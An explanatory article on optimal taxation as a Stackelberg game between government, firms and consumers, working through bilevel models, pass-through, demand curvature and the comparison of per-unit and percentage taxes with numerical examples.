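# Optimal taxation as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game between government, firms and consumers

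## The sequence of moves and the basic concepts

Optimal taxation is the branch of public economics that studies which taxes a government should choose, given its goals. The choice is difficult largely because people and firms react to taxes. A tax on soft drinks changes a drinks company's most profitable price, and the new price changes what people buy, so both tax revenue and sugar consumption depend on decisions the government does not make. Leader-follower models represent this as a game with a fixed order of moves. The government is the leader, so it moves first and anticipates the others' responses. Firms and consumers are followers, who each observe the earlier moves and then do what is best for themselves. Economists call these Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 analysed markets with a leading firm.

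A simple example shows why the government needs to anticipate firms' reactions. Suppose one firm sells a syrup that costs 2 euros a bottle to make, and buyers take 10 − *p* thousand bottles a week at a price of *p* euros. Without a tax, the firm earns most by charging 6 euros, and it sells 4 thousand bottles. The government wants to reduce sales to 3 thousand, which requires a shelf price of 7 euros. It needs a tax of 2 euros a bottle, because the firm absorbs half the tax by lowering its own price. A naive regulator sets the tax as if firms would not change their own prices, so it would choose a tax of 1 euro. The shelf price would then rise only to 6.50 euros, and sales would fall only to 3.5 thousand.

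### Who moves when, and who knows what

The government announces a tax. Firms see it and set their prices. Consumers see the prices and decide what to buy, which ends the game.

The players need different amounts of knowledge. Consumers need to know only the prices they face. The firm needs to know the tax, its own costs and how consumers react to prices, but not the government's motives, because the tax is already set when the firm acts. The government needs to know the most, including the firm's costs and aims and how consumers react. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe this asymmetry as the usual case, in which the leader has complete knowledge of the follower's strategies and the follower only observes the leader's decision and reacts. *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (2026) makes the same assumption about a government that taxes an online platform on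 each unit of algorithmic amplification. The government knows the platform's objective and how hate speech spreads, while the platform knows the tax and the spreading process. This is a strong assumption, since real tax authorities rarely know a firm's costs that well.

The way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means starting with the last mover. For the syrup:

1. **Consumers.** At any price *p* they buy 10 − *p* thousand bottles.
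2. **The firm.** With a tax of *t* per bottle it keeps *p* − 2 − *t* on each one and sells 10 − *p* thousand. Profit is zero at a price of 2 + *t*, where the margin vanishes, and zero again at 10, where the buyers do. It peaks halfway between, at *p* = 6 + *t*/2.
3. **The government.** It now knows that a tax of *t* leads to sales of 4 − *t*/2 thousand. To get 3 thousand it sets *t* = 2.

The firm's rule, 6 + *t*/2, is its best response, meaning its optimal choice given what others have chosen before it. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the followers' best responses and a leader's choice that is optimal given those responses. The responses must cover taxes the government never levies, because it cannot compare a tax of 2 with a tax of 3 without knowing what the firm would do under each.

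Backward induction also rules out empty threats. Suppose the firm threatens to add twice the amount of any tax to its price. Under a 2-euro tax, the shelf price would be 10 euros and the firm would sell nothing. Once the tax is in force, the firm therefore has no reason to carry out the threat, and the government can ignore it when setting the tax. This reasoning also assumes that the government will keep to the tax it announced after firms have reacted, which governments do not always do.

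### The programme in symbols

Write *t* for the tax, *p* for the list of prices and *x* for the list of purchases. The whole game then fits on three lines:

$$\max_{t \in T} \; W\big(t,\, p^*(t),\, x^*(p^*(t))\big)$$

$$\text{where, for each } t,\quad p^*(t) \text{ solves } \max_{p \ge 0} \; \Pi\big(t,\, p,\, x^*(p)\big)$$

$$\text{and, for each } p,\quad x^*(p) \text{ solves } \max_{x \in X} \; U(p,\, x)$$

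In the top line, the government chooses a tax *t* from the set *T* of available taxes to maximize social welfare *W*. It controls only *t*, and the lines below determine the prices and purchases that *W* depends on.

The middle line is the firm's problem. The firm takes *t* as fixed and chooses prices to maximise its profit Π. Purchases are written as a function, *x*\*(*p*), because the firm must account for how consumers would respond to every price it might consider. The firm is therefore a follower of the government and a leader to the consumers.

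The bottom line is the consumers' problem. They take prices as fixed and choose the affordable purchases *x* that give them the most satisfaction *U*. The tax does not appear in this line because it affects consumers only through the price.

This is a three-level programme, an optimisation problem with two others nested inside it. *Optimal policy design for the sugar tax* (Geyskens, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2018) uses this arrangement. The government chooses a tax rate on sugary drinks, a company then sets one price for its sugary drink and one for its sugar-free drink, and each consumer chooses one of the two drinks or neither. Welfare is the sum of consumers' utility, the company's after-tax earnings and the tax revenue.

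When several firms compete, no single maximisation describes their choices, so the middle line becomes a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's choice is its best response to the others' choices. In *When Nash Meets Stackelberg* (2019), governments are the leaders, and the energy producers in each country are followers that compete in this way. In some cases the producers pay a carbon tax proportional to their emissions.

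Many tax models get by with two levels. An individual shopper is too small to influence the price and has no strategy beyond buying or not buying, so the modeller can solve the bottom line once and for all and store the answer as a demand function *D*(*p*), the quantity that consumers buy at each price. For a firm with one product and a unit cost of *c*, what remains is

$$\max_{t} \; W\big(t,\, p^*(t),\, D(p^*(t))\big) \quad \text{where } p^*(t) \text{ solves } \max_{p} \; (p - c - t)\, D(p).$$

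This is a bilevel programme, an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem among its constraints. The function *D* represents the consumers. It contains everything about them that the firm needs, and the government can use it to calculate what buyers gain or lose, at least when their spending on the product is small enough that income effects do not matter.

Pujara and Sinha give the general form in the notation of that field, where the leader chooses *x* and the follower *y*:

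$$\min_{x,\,y} \; F(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x, y) \le 0, \quad y \in \Psi(x),$$

$$\Psi(x) = \arg\min_{y} \,\{\, f(x, y) : g(x, y) \le 0 \,\}.$$

In a tax model, *x* is the tax, *y* is the price, *F* is the negative of social welfare and *f* is the negative of profit. The constraints *g* restrict the firm, such as through a legal price cap, and the constraints *G* restrict the government. The reaction set Ψ(*x*) contains the follower's best responses to *x*. If there is more than one, the problem is not fully specified without a rule for which one the follower picks.

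This problem differs from ordinary optimisation because *y* must lie in Ψ(*x*). Suppose the government needs 10 thousand euros a week from the syrup. If it could set both the tax and the price, it could choose a tax of 4 and a price of 6, which would raise 16 thousand euros and just cover the firm's costs. But the firm sets the price. At a tax of 4 it charges 8 and sells 2 thousand bottles, so the government raises 8 thousand euros, and no other tax raises more. The government therefore cannot meet its target, although it could if the firm's own optimisation were not a constraint. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* that a bilevel problem can have no feasible solution even when the same problem without the follower's objective has many.

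### Taxes, surpluses and pass-through

A **per-unit tax** is a fixed sum on each unit sold, such as 2 euros a bottle. An **ad valorem tax** is a percentage of a price, so its rate depends on which price is used. If a bottle costs 6.25 euros in the shop and 1.25 of that goes to the treasury, the tax is 20% of the price the consumer pays, or 25% of the price before tax. Both kinds of tax are common. In Geyskens and colleagues' 2018 list of sugar taxes, France charged 7.53 euros per 100 litres and Mexico one peso per litre, while Colombia charged 20% and Saudi Arabia 50%.

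The choice between a percentage tax and a per-unit tax matters once a firm has market power. The syrup maker charges 6.25 euros under the 20% tax on the consumer price. A per-unit tax of 50 cents leads to the same price and sales, but the percentage tax raises about 4.7 thousand euros a week and the per-unit tax about 1.9 thousand. Adachi and Fabinger (2022) note in *Pass-through, welfare, and incidence under imperfect competition* that the two taxes are equivalent for a given revenue under perfect competition.

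The remaining terms measure who gains and who loses. The table shows them for the syrup before and after a tax of 2 euros per unit.

| | No tax | Tax of 2 euros a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the consumer (euros) | 6 | 7 |
| Bottles sold (thousands a week) | 4 | 3 |
| Consumer surplus (thousand euros) | 8 | 4.5 |
| Profit after tax (thousand euros) | 16 | 9 |
| Tax revenue (thousand euros) | 0 | 6 |
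| Total surplus (thousand euros) | 24 | 19.5 |

**Consumer surplus** is what buyers would have been willing to pay, minus what they paid. Someone who would have given 9 euros for a bottle and got it for 6 has a surplus of 3, and at that price the surplus on all bottles adds up to 8 thousand euros. **Profit** is the firm's after-tax margin per bottle times the number of bottles it sells. Without the tax, the firm earns 4 euros on each of 4 thousand bottles. **Total surplus** is the sum of consumer surplus, after-tax profit and tax revenue, and Adachi and Fabinger use it as their measure of social welfare. The tax payment itself cancels out, because the treasury receives what the firm pays. Total surplus still falls by 4.5 thousand euros, because people no longer buy a thousand bottles that were worth 6.50 euros each on average to them and cost 2 to make. By this measure alone the tax is a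 mistake, so a case for it has to rest on something else, such as damage to health that buyers ignore or a public need for the money.

**Pass-through** is the rise in the consumer price for each euro added to the per-unit tax. The 2-euro tax raised the price of the syrup by 1 euro, so its pass-through is one half. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, write it as the derivative d*p*/d*t* and trace its analysis under monopoly back to Cournot's 1838 work. Their formula gives one half for any monopolist with a constant unit cost and a straight-line demand curve. Other demand curves give other values, some above one.

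### Where the models come from

Two research traditions arrived at this structure separately. The older one is public economics. According to Stiglitz, in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, the economist A. C. Pigou asked Frank Ramsey how best to raise revenue from taxes on goods, given that they distort what people buy. Ramsey's answer appeared in 1927, and Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees built a general theory on it nearly half a century later.

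The government already moves first in optimal tax theory. Diamond and Mirrlees (1971), in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, include the firms' profit maximisation among the government's constraints, so their problem is effectively one optimisation nested inside another. Their firms are competitive, take prices as given and earn no profit in equilibrium, and the consumer price is the producer price plus the tax. But suitable producer prices can induce such firms to carry out any technically possible production plan, so the government can choose the plan directly, and the firms' profit maximisation drops out of the constraints.

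The second tradition, in operations research, studied the nested problem itself. Stackelberg's leader was a firm competing with another firm, but the same mathematics applies to other leaders and followers. Kleinert and colleagues credit the first use of the formulation as an optimisation problem to Bracken and McGill, who applied it in 1973 to finding the cheapest mix of weapons. In 1977, Wilfred Candler and Roger Norton applied it to economic policy at the World Bank. Their *Multi-level programming and development policy* split a policy question into a "behavioral" problem, forecasting how the economy reacts, and a "policy" problem, choosing among the outcomes. Earlier optimisation models had usually solved only one of these, but Candler and Norton solved both together for a model of Mexican agriculture. They found that the frontier of what was technically possible could be quite irrelevant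 to policy, because it ignored what farmers and others wanted. Taxes became the leader's explicit instrument in *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing* (1996), where the leader sets tolls to maximise revenue and drivers choose their routes in response. The approach is now routine, and *Incorporating circular economy policies into product supply chains using bilevel optimization* (2026), a case study of coffee packaging, tabulates a series of such models built around carbon taxes and subsidies.

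Some public economists have studied how to tax firms with market power. Laffont and Maskin (1987), in *Monopoly with Asymmetric Information About Quality*, call it long-standing conventional wisdom that taxes can keep a monopolist in check if distribution is set aside, and they cite a 1978 result by Guesnerie and Laffont on the limits of simple linear taxes for that purpose. But Adachi and Fabinger observe that most studies of the welfare effects of taxes assume perfect competition. They quote a 2015 textbook in which Stiglitz and Rosengard write that there is "no widely accepted theory of firm behavior in oligopoly", a market with a few large sellers.

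The leader-follower game extends the competitive theory by letting firms set their own prices. If many competing firms made the syrup at a constant cost of 2 euros a bottle, competition would keep the pre-tax price at 2 euros whatever tax the government set. A 1-euro tax would then raise the shelf price by exactly 1 euro, as the naive regulator assumes.

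## How consumers and firms respond to a tax

### From individual choices to demand

Backward induction starts with the consumers, and most models of this kind treat their decisions as discrete choices. A shopper knows what each product on a short list is worth to them in money and buys the one whose worth exceeds its price by the most. If every product costs more than it is worth, the shopper buys nothing.

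Adding up these choices gives demand, which depends on how people's valuations differ. Suppose there is one product, and consumers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price *p*, everyone with a value above *p* buys, which is a fraction 1 − *p* of all consumers, so demand is *D*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. Each person buys one unit or none, so the straight demand line comes entirely from the differences between people. Gao and Luo (2026) analyze this market in *Fair Commodity Taxation*, with a single seller whose production costs are zero. It is the running example from here on. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) shows that, under suitable conditions, linear demand for several competing products can also be derived from individual choices.

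Real buyers' values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an applied model can instead use a list of fixed consumer types. In the sugar-tax model of Geyskens and colleagues, each consumer has a fixed liking for the sugary drink and for the sugar-free one, and buys a fixed amount of whichever they prefer at the current prices. Demand then changes in steps, and so does the firm's response to a tax. Suppose half the buyers value a product at 1, the other half value it at 0.6, and production is free. The seller will charge either 1 or 0.6, because any price in between loses the second group and earns less from the first than a price of 1 would. Under a per-unit tax *t*, the seller earns 0.6 − *t* per potential buyer at the low price and (1 − *t*)/2 at the high price, so the low price is better as long as *t* is below 0.2. A tax of 0.19 therefore leaves the price at 0.6, while a tax of 0.21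 raises it to 1 and halves sales.

With two drinks, each pair of prices is a point on a plane, which straight lines divide into regions. On each line, a consumer is about to either stop buying a drink or switch to the other one. Within a region, consumers' choices stay the same, so the company gains by raising its prices until it reaches a corner where lines cross. Some consumers are indifferent there, and Geyskens and colleagues assume that they choose whatever brings the company the most revenue.

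The alternative is to estimate a smooth distribution of tastes from sales data. The simplest version is the logit model. Consumer *i* gets utility δ*ⱼ* − α*pⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ* from product *j*, where δ*ⱼ* is the product's general appeal, α is sensitivity to price and *eᵢⱼ* is a random personal taste. If the tastes follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the share of consumers who choose product *j* has a simple formula:

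$$s_j = \frac{e^{\delta_j - \alpha p_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{\delta_k - \alpha p_k}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option, which is buying none of the modelled products. Demand is the share multiplied by the number of potential buyers, so the analyst must decide who counts as a potential buyer. Miravete, Seim and Thurk (2018), in *Market Power and the Laffer Curve*, study spirits in Pennsylvania and define the potential market as all alcohol bought to drink outside bars and restaurants, so a household that buys beer has chosen the outside option.

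In a plain logit model, when a gin's price rises, the buyers it loses spread over all the other products in proportion to their market shares, so more of them go to a popular vodka than to a less popular gin. A nested logit corrects this by grouping similar products, so that people who leave one gin tend to pick another. A random-coefficient logit lets price sensitivity and tastes vary from person to person, partly with income, age or education. Miravete and colleagues combine the two. They simulate 200 consumers for each of 456 local markets, compute each consumer's probability of buying each bottle, and average the results. Averaging probabilities gives a smooth demand function, without the steps that a short list of fixed consumer types produces.

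### A monopolist and a per-unit tax

In the running example the firm keeps *p* − *t* on each unit and sells 1 − *p* units, so its profit is (*p* − *t*)(1 − *p*). A slightly higher price earns a little more on each of the 1 − *p* units sold and loses the margin *p* − *t* on the buyers who leave. At the best price the two effects balance, so 1 − *p* = *p* − *t*. Everything else follows:

$$p = \frac{1+t}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{1-t}{2}, \qquad \text{profit} = \frac{(1-t)^2}{4},$$

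$$\text{consumer surplus} = \frac{(1-t)^2}{8}, \qquad \text{revenue} = \frac{t(1-t)}{2}.$$

The margin and the quantity both equal (1 − *t*)/2, so profit is (1 − *t*)²/4. Consumer surplus is the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price. The formulas hold for any tax from 0 to 1.

| Per-unit tax | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the consumer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Quantity | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
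| Profit after tax | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.063 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.031 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Total surplus | 0.375 | 0.320 | 0.219 |

Gao and Luo solve the pricing rule for the tax that produces a given consumer price. For a price of *k*, the government must set a tax of 2*k* − 1, so a price of 0.6 requires a tax of 0.2. This tax equals the firm's marginal revenue at that price, because the firm keeps selling until the extra income from one more unit, after cutting the price for everybody, falls to the level of the tax.

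Starting from no tax, a tax of one cent costs the firm about one cent per unit. Changing its price recovers almost none of this, because the firm was already charging the most profitable price and a small move away from it barely changes profit. Consumers pay another half cent per unit, so together they and the firm lose about one and a half times what the treasury collects. Weyl and Fabinger state that under monopoly in general, the firm bears the whole of a small tax and consumers bear an additional amount equal to the pass-through. In a competitive market with no existing tax, firms and consumers split the first cent between them.

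The outcome is the same whether the firm or the buyer pays the tax to the government. If buyers had to pay it at the till, each would be willing to pay the firm *t* less. The firm would lower its posted price by *t*, and each buyer would still pay (1 + *t*)/2 in total.

### Why the shape of demand matters

The pass-through of one half is a consequence of the straight demand line. For any smooth demand function and a constant unit cost *c*, the same balancing of gains and losses gives the condition

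$$D(p) + (p - c - t)\,D'(p) = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = c + t - \frac{D(p)}{D'(p)}.$$

Here *D*′ is the slope of demand, a negative number, so the last term is the firm's mark-up over cost and tax. A higher tax raises the price directly and also changes the mark-up. Differentiating both sides with respect to *t* gives the pass-through

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{2 - \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{D(p)\,D''(p)}{D'(p)^2}.$$

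The number κ is the curvature of demand. It is zero when the demand curve is a straight line, negative when the curve bows outwards and positive when the curve bows inwards. It cannot exceed 2 at the firm's best price, because profit would then be at a minimum there.

The curvature of demand determines how buyers' sensitivity changes as the price rises. When demand is linear, each further cent drives away the same number of customers from a shrinking total, so raising the price becomes steadily less attractive and the firm absorbs part of the tax. When demand has a long tail of keen buyers, those who remain at high prices are hard to drive away, and the firm may raise its price by more than the tax, which economists call overshifting. The table gives the response for four demand functions, with a positive unit cost. The last column is for the percentage tax derived below.

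| Demand | Curvature κ | Pass-through of a per-unit tax | Pre-tax price when a percentage tax rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(1 − *p*) | −1 | 1/3 | falls |
| 1 − *p* | 0 | 1/2 | falls |
| *e*^(−*p*) | 1 | 1 | falls |
| 1/*p*² | 3/2 | 2 | does not move |

The threshold for pass-through is κ = 1. Below it, demand is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave curve, and the price rises by less than the tax. *Functional Forms for Tractable Economic Models* (2016) uses this threshold to classify the demand functions that common statistical distributions generate. Miravete and colleagues observe that most of the specifications economists use are log-concave, so a researcher who picks one rules out overshifting by a monopolist before looking at any data.

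Logit demand restricts pass-through even more. Its curvature is 1 − *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the product's share of all potential buyers. With other firms' prices held fixed, the pass-through of a firm with one product is therefore 1 − *s*. If a tenth of potential buyers choose its product, the firm passes on 90% of a tax, whatever the sales data contain. Miravete, Seim and Thurk, in *Elasticity and Curvature of Discrete Choice Demand Models*, argue for letting both price sensitivity and product tastes differ between consumers to loosen this link between share and pass-through. As the price rises, the price-sensitive customers leave first, which leaves the firm with a more loyal group.

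This is hard to settle from data, because a good estimate of how much demand falls when prices rise is not enough to determine the curvature. Koh (2026), in *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly*, cites simulations on cereal data in which different estimated models had similar average price sensitivities and mark-ups but substantially different pass-through. Weyl and Fabinger suggest inferring the curvature from something better measured. If willingness to pay for a product were proportional to income, for example, the income distribution would determine the shape of the demand curve. With a constant unit cost, their formula then gives a pass-through between 1.5 and 3 for the upper tail of incomes in most countries. Pass-through is lower for low and middle incomes, where the distribution is much less stretched. Few goods fit the assumption exactly, but it gives a reason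 to expect overshifting for luxuries, which a straight demand line would never predict.

How much of a tax a monopolist passes on to consumers also depends on its costs. Lukač, Puljić and Kojić (2024), in *Maximizing tax revenue for profit maximizing monopolist with the Cobb-Douglas production function*, write the monopolist's problem as a bilevel programme with linear demand. With constant returns to scale, every unit costs the same to make, and the consumer price rises by half the tax. In their example with decreasing returns, each unit costs more to make than the last. A firm that sells less because of the tax therefore avoids making its most expensive units, and the price rises by about 37% of the tax.

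### The response to a percentage tax

Miravete and colleagues analyse a tax of τ on the pre-tax price. The firm chooses a pre-tax price *p_w*, and the consumer pays *p_r* = (1 + τ)*p_w*. Profit is (*p_w* − *c*)*D*(*p_r*). Adding one cent to the pre-tax price adds 1 + τ cents to the shelf price, so the condition for the best price is

$$D(p_r) + (p_w - c)(1+\tau)\,D'(p_r) = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p_w - c}{p_w} = \frac{1}{|\varepsilon|}.$$

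Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases when the shelf price rises by one per cent. The mark-up, as a share of the pre-tax price, is large where buyers react little. Differentiating the condition with respect to τ, and remembering that the shelf price depends on both τ and *p_w*, gives

$$\eta = \frac{dp_w}{d\tau}\cdot\frac{\tau}{p_w} = -\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\cdot\frac{1 + 1/|\varepsilon| - \kappa}{2-\kappa}.$$

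This η is the percentage change in the pre-tax price when the tax rate rises by one per cent of its current value. Its sign depends on whether κ is smaller than 1 + 1/|ε|. Log-concave demand always meets this condition because its κ is below 1, so the firm lowers its pre-tax price when the tax goes up. Under constant elasticity, as with 1/*p*², κ equals 1 + 1/|ε| exactly, so the firm leaves its pre-tax price unchanged and the naive regulator happens to be right. Large-scale economic models often assume constant elasticity for convenience, and anyone who uses such a model to study taxes is assuming that firms don't change their pre-tax prices in response.

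There is a shortcut to the same result. Written in terms of the shelf price, the profit is

$$\frac{1}{1+\tau}\,\big[\,p_r - (1+\tau)\,c\,\big]\,D(p_r).$$

The fraction in front scales profit up or down without changing which price is best. The rest of the expression is the profit of an untaxed firm whose unit cost is (1 + τ)*c* instead of *c*. A percentage tax therefore has the same effect on the shelf price as a per-unit tax of τ*c*. The syrup maker, with a unit cost of 2 euros and a tax of 25% on the pre-tax price, sets its shelf price as if each bottle cost 2.50 euros to make. It lowers its pre-tax price from 6 euros to 5, which makes the shelf price 6.25. A regulator who assumed the pre-tax price would stay at 6 euros would have expected a shelf price of 7.50.

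When the firm's cost is zero, a tax equal to a share *v* of the consumer price has no cost to scale up. In the running example, the firm keeps (1 − *v*)*p*(1 − *p*), so its best price is one half at every rate below 100%. The tax takes a share of the profit but leaves the price, the quantity and the consumers' surplus unchanged. Tax revenue is *v*/4, which approaches a quarter as the rate approaches 100%, while no per-unit tax can raise more than an eighth. At exactly 100%, the firm earns nothing at any price and has no reason to prefer one over another.

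A positive cost ends this neutrality. The price becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c}{1-v}\right).$$

With a cost of 0.2, the untaxed price is 0.6. A tax of half the consumer price doubles the effective cost to 0.4 and raises the price to 0.7. Once the tax rate reaches 80%, the effective cost is 1. No buyer values the product that highly, so the market closes. Some applied models assume zero production costs. In Geyskens and colleagues' model, for example, the company maximises after-tax revenue, so a percentage tax on its sugary drink can change prices only by shifting the company's choice between its two drinks.

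The firm's response also affects how soon raising the tax rate starts to reduce revenue. If the tax is 50% of the pre-tax price and that price doesn't change, a further increase reduces revenue once the elasticity at the shelf price is beyond −3. If demand is linear and a monopolist lowers its pre-tax price in response, the exact condition of Miravete and colleagues puts the turning point at about −5.8. Their simplified cut-off of −5 is slightly too close to zero, since a higher rate still raises revenue at an elasticity of −5.5.

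### Several firms

With more than one firm, the followers react to each other as well as to the tax. In Cournot's model, *n* firms make the same product and each decides how much to sell, and the price is whatever clears the market. In the running example the price is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total amount on sale. If the other firms together sell *R*, a firm that sells *q* earns (1 − *R* − *q* − *t*)*q*, and its best response is

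$$q = \frac{1 - t - R}{2}.$$

A firm cannot work out this number without a view of what its rivals will do, and they are in the same position. In the Nash equilibrium of this example all firms sell the same amount, so *R* = (*n* − 1)*q*, and solving gives *q* = (1 − *t*)/(*n* + 1). The price is then

$$p = \frac{1 + nt}{n+1}.$$

The government now has to anticipate this equilibrium instead of one firm's decision. In this example, each tax leads to only one equilibrium, so it is clear which one the government should anticipate.

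Pass-through is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is one half for a monopolist, two thirds for two firms and nine tenths for nine. As the number of firms grows, they have a smaller mark-up from which to absorb the tax, and the untaxed price falls from 0.5 with one firm to 0.1 with nine. For other demand curves, Weyl and Fabinger's general formula gives a pass-through of 1/(1 + (1 − κ)/*n*) when unit costs are constant. Adding firms moves this towards 1, so competition raises pass-through if a monopolist would pass on half the tax and lowers it if a monopolist would pass on double the tax.

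Cournot firms choose quantities, but the firms in most applied tax models choose prices. If their products were identical and their costs equal and constant, they would undercut each other until the price equalled cost plus tax, and the tax would pass through in full. Price-setting firms keep a mark-up when their products differ. Koh gives an example with two such firms, each with a unit cost of 1 and an untaxed price of 2. Firm 1 sells 1.5 − *p*₁ + 0.75*p*₂, and firm 2's demand is symmetric. Suppose the government taxes both products by 10 cents. If its rival's price stayed fixed, each firm would raise its own price by 5 cents. But an increase in the rival's price gives a firm room to charge more, and it adds 3/8 of that increase to its own price. The first 5 cents therefore leads to another 1.9 cents, then another 0.7, and the increases eventually total 8 cents. An analyst who studied one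 firm in isolation would predict a pass-through of 0.5 instead of the actual 0.8.

If only one of the two products is taxed, Koh's formula predicts that its price rises by 5.8 cents and the price of its untaxed rival rises by 2.2 cents. The untaxed firm raises its price only because its competitor has become more expensive. A tax on sugary drinks could therefore raise the price of a competitor's sugar-free drink.

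The outcome changes again if one company owns both products. When it raises the price of one brand, some of the customers that brand loses switch to the company's other brands, and it takes those sales into account when setting prices. Under logit demand, with rivals' prices fixed, a firm whose taxed product has a 20% share of potential buyers passes on 80 cents of each euro of tax and lowers the price of its other products by 20 cents to attract customers to them. Miravete and colleagues calculate such prices for 37 distillers with 312 products in total, with each distiller setting the prices of its whole range as a best response to the others.

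### Per-unit and percentage taxes compared

As the syrup example showed, a percentage tax on a firm with market power can raise more money than a per-unit tax at the same shelf price. *The Comparison of Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Uncertainty* (Kotsogiannis and Serfes, 2010) traces the idea that percentage taxes might be more efficient to Knut Wicksell in 1896, and its proof for monopoly to Daniel Suits and Richard Musgrave in 1953.

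The argument rests on the effective cost. For any per-unit tax *t*, choose the share *v* of the consumer price so that *c*/(1 − *v*) = *c* + *t*. The firm then faces the same effective cost under both taxes and charges the same price. Its profit under the percentage tax is

$$(1-v)\left(p - \frac{c}{1-v}\right)D(p) = (1-v)\,(p - c - t)\,D(p),$$

which is a fraction 1 − *v* of its profit under the per-unit tax. Buyers pay the same as before, so the missing share of the profit goes to the treasury. For the syrup, the gap in revenue between the 20% tax and the 50-cent tax is therefore one fifth of a profit of 14.1 thousand euros a week, or 2.8 thousand.

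A government that does not want the extra money can lower the rate. A tax of just under 8% of the consumer price raises the same 1.9 thousand euros as the 50-cent tax, with a shelf price of 6.09 euros instead of 6.25. The firm also gains slightly in this case, with a profit of 14.12 thousand euros instead of 14.06 thousand, because it sells more bottles. Susan Skeath and Gregory Trandel proved that a monopolist, its customers and the treasury can all gain from such a switch. According to a 1996 article by Myles on combining the two taxes, they found that with several firms, linear demand and constant costs, this holds only if there are few firms and the taxes are large.

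The weaker claim, that society as a whole gains, holds more widely. Delipalla and Keen, in *The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition*, study oligopolies with a fixed number of firms and with free entry. In both settings, relying mainly on percentage taxes goes with a lower consumer price and higher revenue and, when new firms cannot enter, with lower profits. If neither tax can be negative, the best mixture they find contains no per-unit tax.

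Myles calls that condition arbitrary, and the running example supports him. If the government combines a tax of 99% of the consumer price with a subsidy of 0.01 per unit, the firm's profit becomes 0.01(1 + *p*)(1 − *p*), which is largest at a price of zero. The monopolist then gives the product away, every buyer gets one, and the scheme costs the government 0.01 per buyer. The percentage tax makes the firm nearly indifferent to its price, so a tiny subsidy is enough to change the price it chooses. But the calculation leaves out the costs of a factory and research, which a firm with almost no profit cannot pay.

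The same reasoning predicts how far each tax moves prices. Starting from no tax, a small percentage tax raises the effective cost by less than a small per-unit tax that would collect the same sum per unit at the original price. The per-unit tax therefore has the larger effect on the price, and the ratio of the two effects is the price divided by the unit cost, which is 3 for the syrup. Delipalla and O'Donnell (1998), in *The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition*, tested the prediction on cigarettes in twelve European Union countries between 1982 and 1997, and found that per-unit taxes raised prices significantly more. That fits market power, but it also fits a rival explanation in which competitive firms adjust quality. A per-unit tax is the same on good and cheap cigarettes, which favours the better ones, while a percentage tax penalises quality.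 Delipalla and O'Donnell acknowledge that the ratio alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. An older objection to the quality explanation is that American manufacturers did not make a different cigarette for the one state with a percentage tax.

Their account of European politics shows why governments might still prefer the per-unit tax. Northern countries, where anti-smoking movements were stronger, relied on per-unit taxes. Southern countries with tobacco growers favoured percentage taxes, which widen the price gap between cheap local brands and multinational ones. Some economists add that a per-unit tax falls directly on the source of the harm, since a cheap cigarette presumably damages health as much as an expensive one. The case for percentage taxes above assumes a single product of fixed quality and does not address this point.

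The classical ranking of percentage and per-unit taxes by revenue also assumes that everyone knows the firms' costs. Kotsogiannis and Serfes drop that assumption for two Cournot firms that receive only a rough signal of what production will cost. A percentage tax magnifies the effect of unexpected costs. When the tax takes half the consumer price, one cent of additional cost has the effect of two, and the variance of output is four times as large as under a per-unit tax. Consumers and firms gain on average from fluctuating prices, because they buy or sell more when conditions are good. The treasury loses, because its revenue per unit under a percentage tax is low when sales are high. If costs are uncertain enough, the per-unit tax can raise more money on average, reversing the classical ranking. Wang, Chou and Keng, in *Reexamining Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Uncertainty*, confirm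 that the per-unit tax may be better when costs are uncertain, but find that when demand is uncertain, the percentage tax keeps its advantage if firms have market power.

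## What the government maximises

Once the government knows what firms will charge under each tax and what consumers will then buy, it only has to rank the outcomes. Many applied models rank them by the sum of consumers' utility, firms' utility and tax revenue, as Geyskens and colleagues do for the sugar tax. Modellers define these three terms in ways that look similar, but in the running example the differences determine whether the best policy is a tax of one half or a subsidy of one.

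### Why the tax payment cancels

Let *V*(*Q*) be the most that buyers would have paid in total for the *Q* units they buy, and let *C*(*Q*) be the cost of making them. With a price *p* and a per-unit tax *t*, the three terms are

$$\underbrace{V(Q) - pQ}_{\text{consumers}} \;+\; \underbrace{pQ - tQ - C(Q)}_{\text{firm}} \;+\; \underbrace{tQ}_{\text{treasury}} \;=\; V(Q) - C(Q).$$

The price and the tax cancel out of total surplus, because whatever one party pays, another receives. Total surplus therefore depends only on what people buy and what it costs to make. The tax affects it only by changing the price, which changes what people buy. For the syrup with a tax of 2 euros, the 3 thousand bottles are worth 25.5 thousand euros to their buyers and cost 6 thousand to make, which gives the total surplus of 19.5 thousand found earlier.

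Any two taxes that lead to the same purchases therefore have the same total surplus. The 20% tax on the syrup and the 50-cent tax both give a total surplus of about 23 thousand euros a week, although the treasury collects two and a half times as much under the percentage tax. A government that prefers the percentage tax because it raises more revenue values revenue more than profit, and the modeller has to include that preference in the objective.

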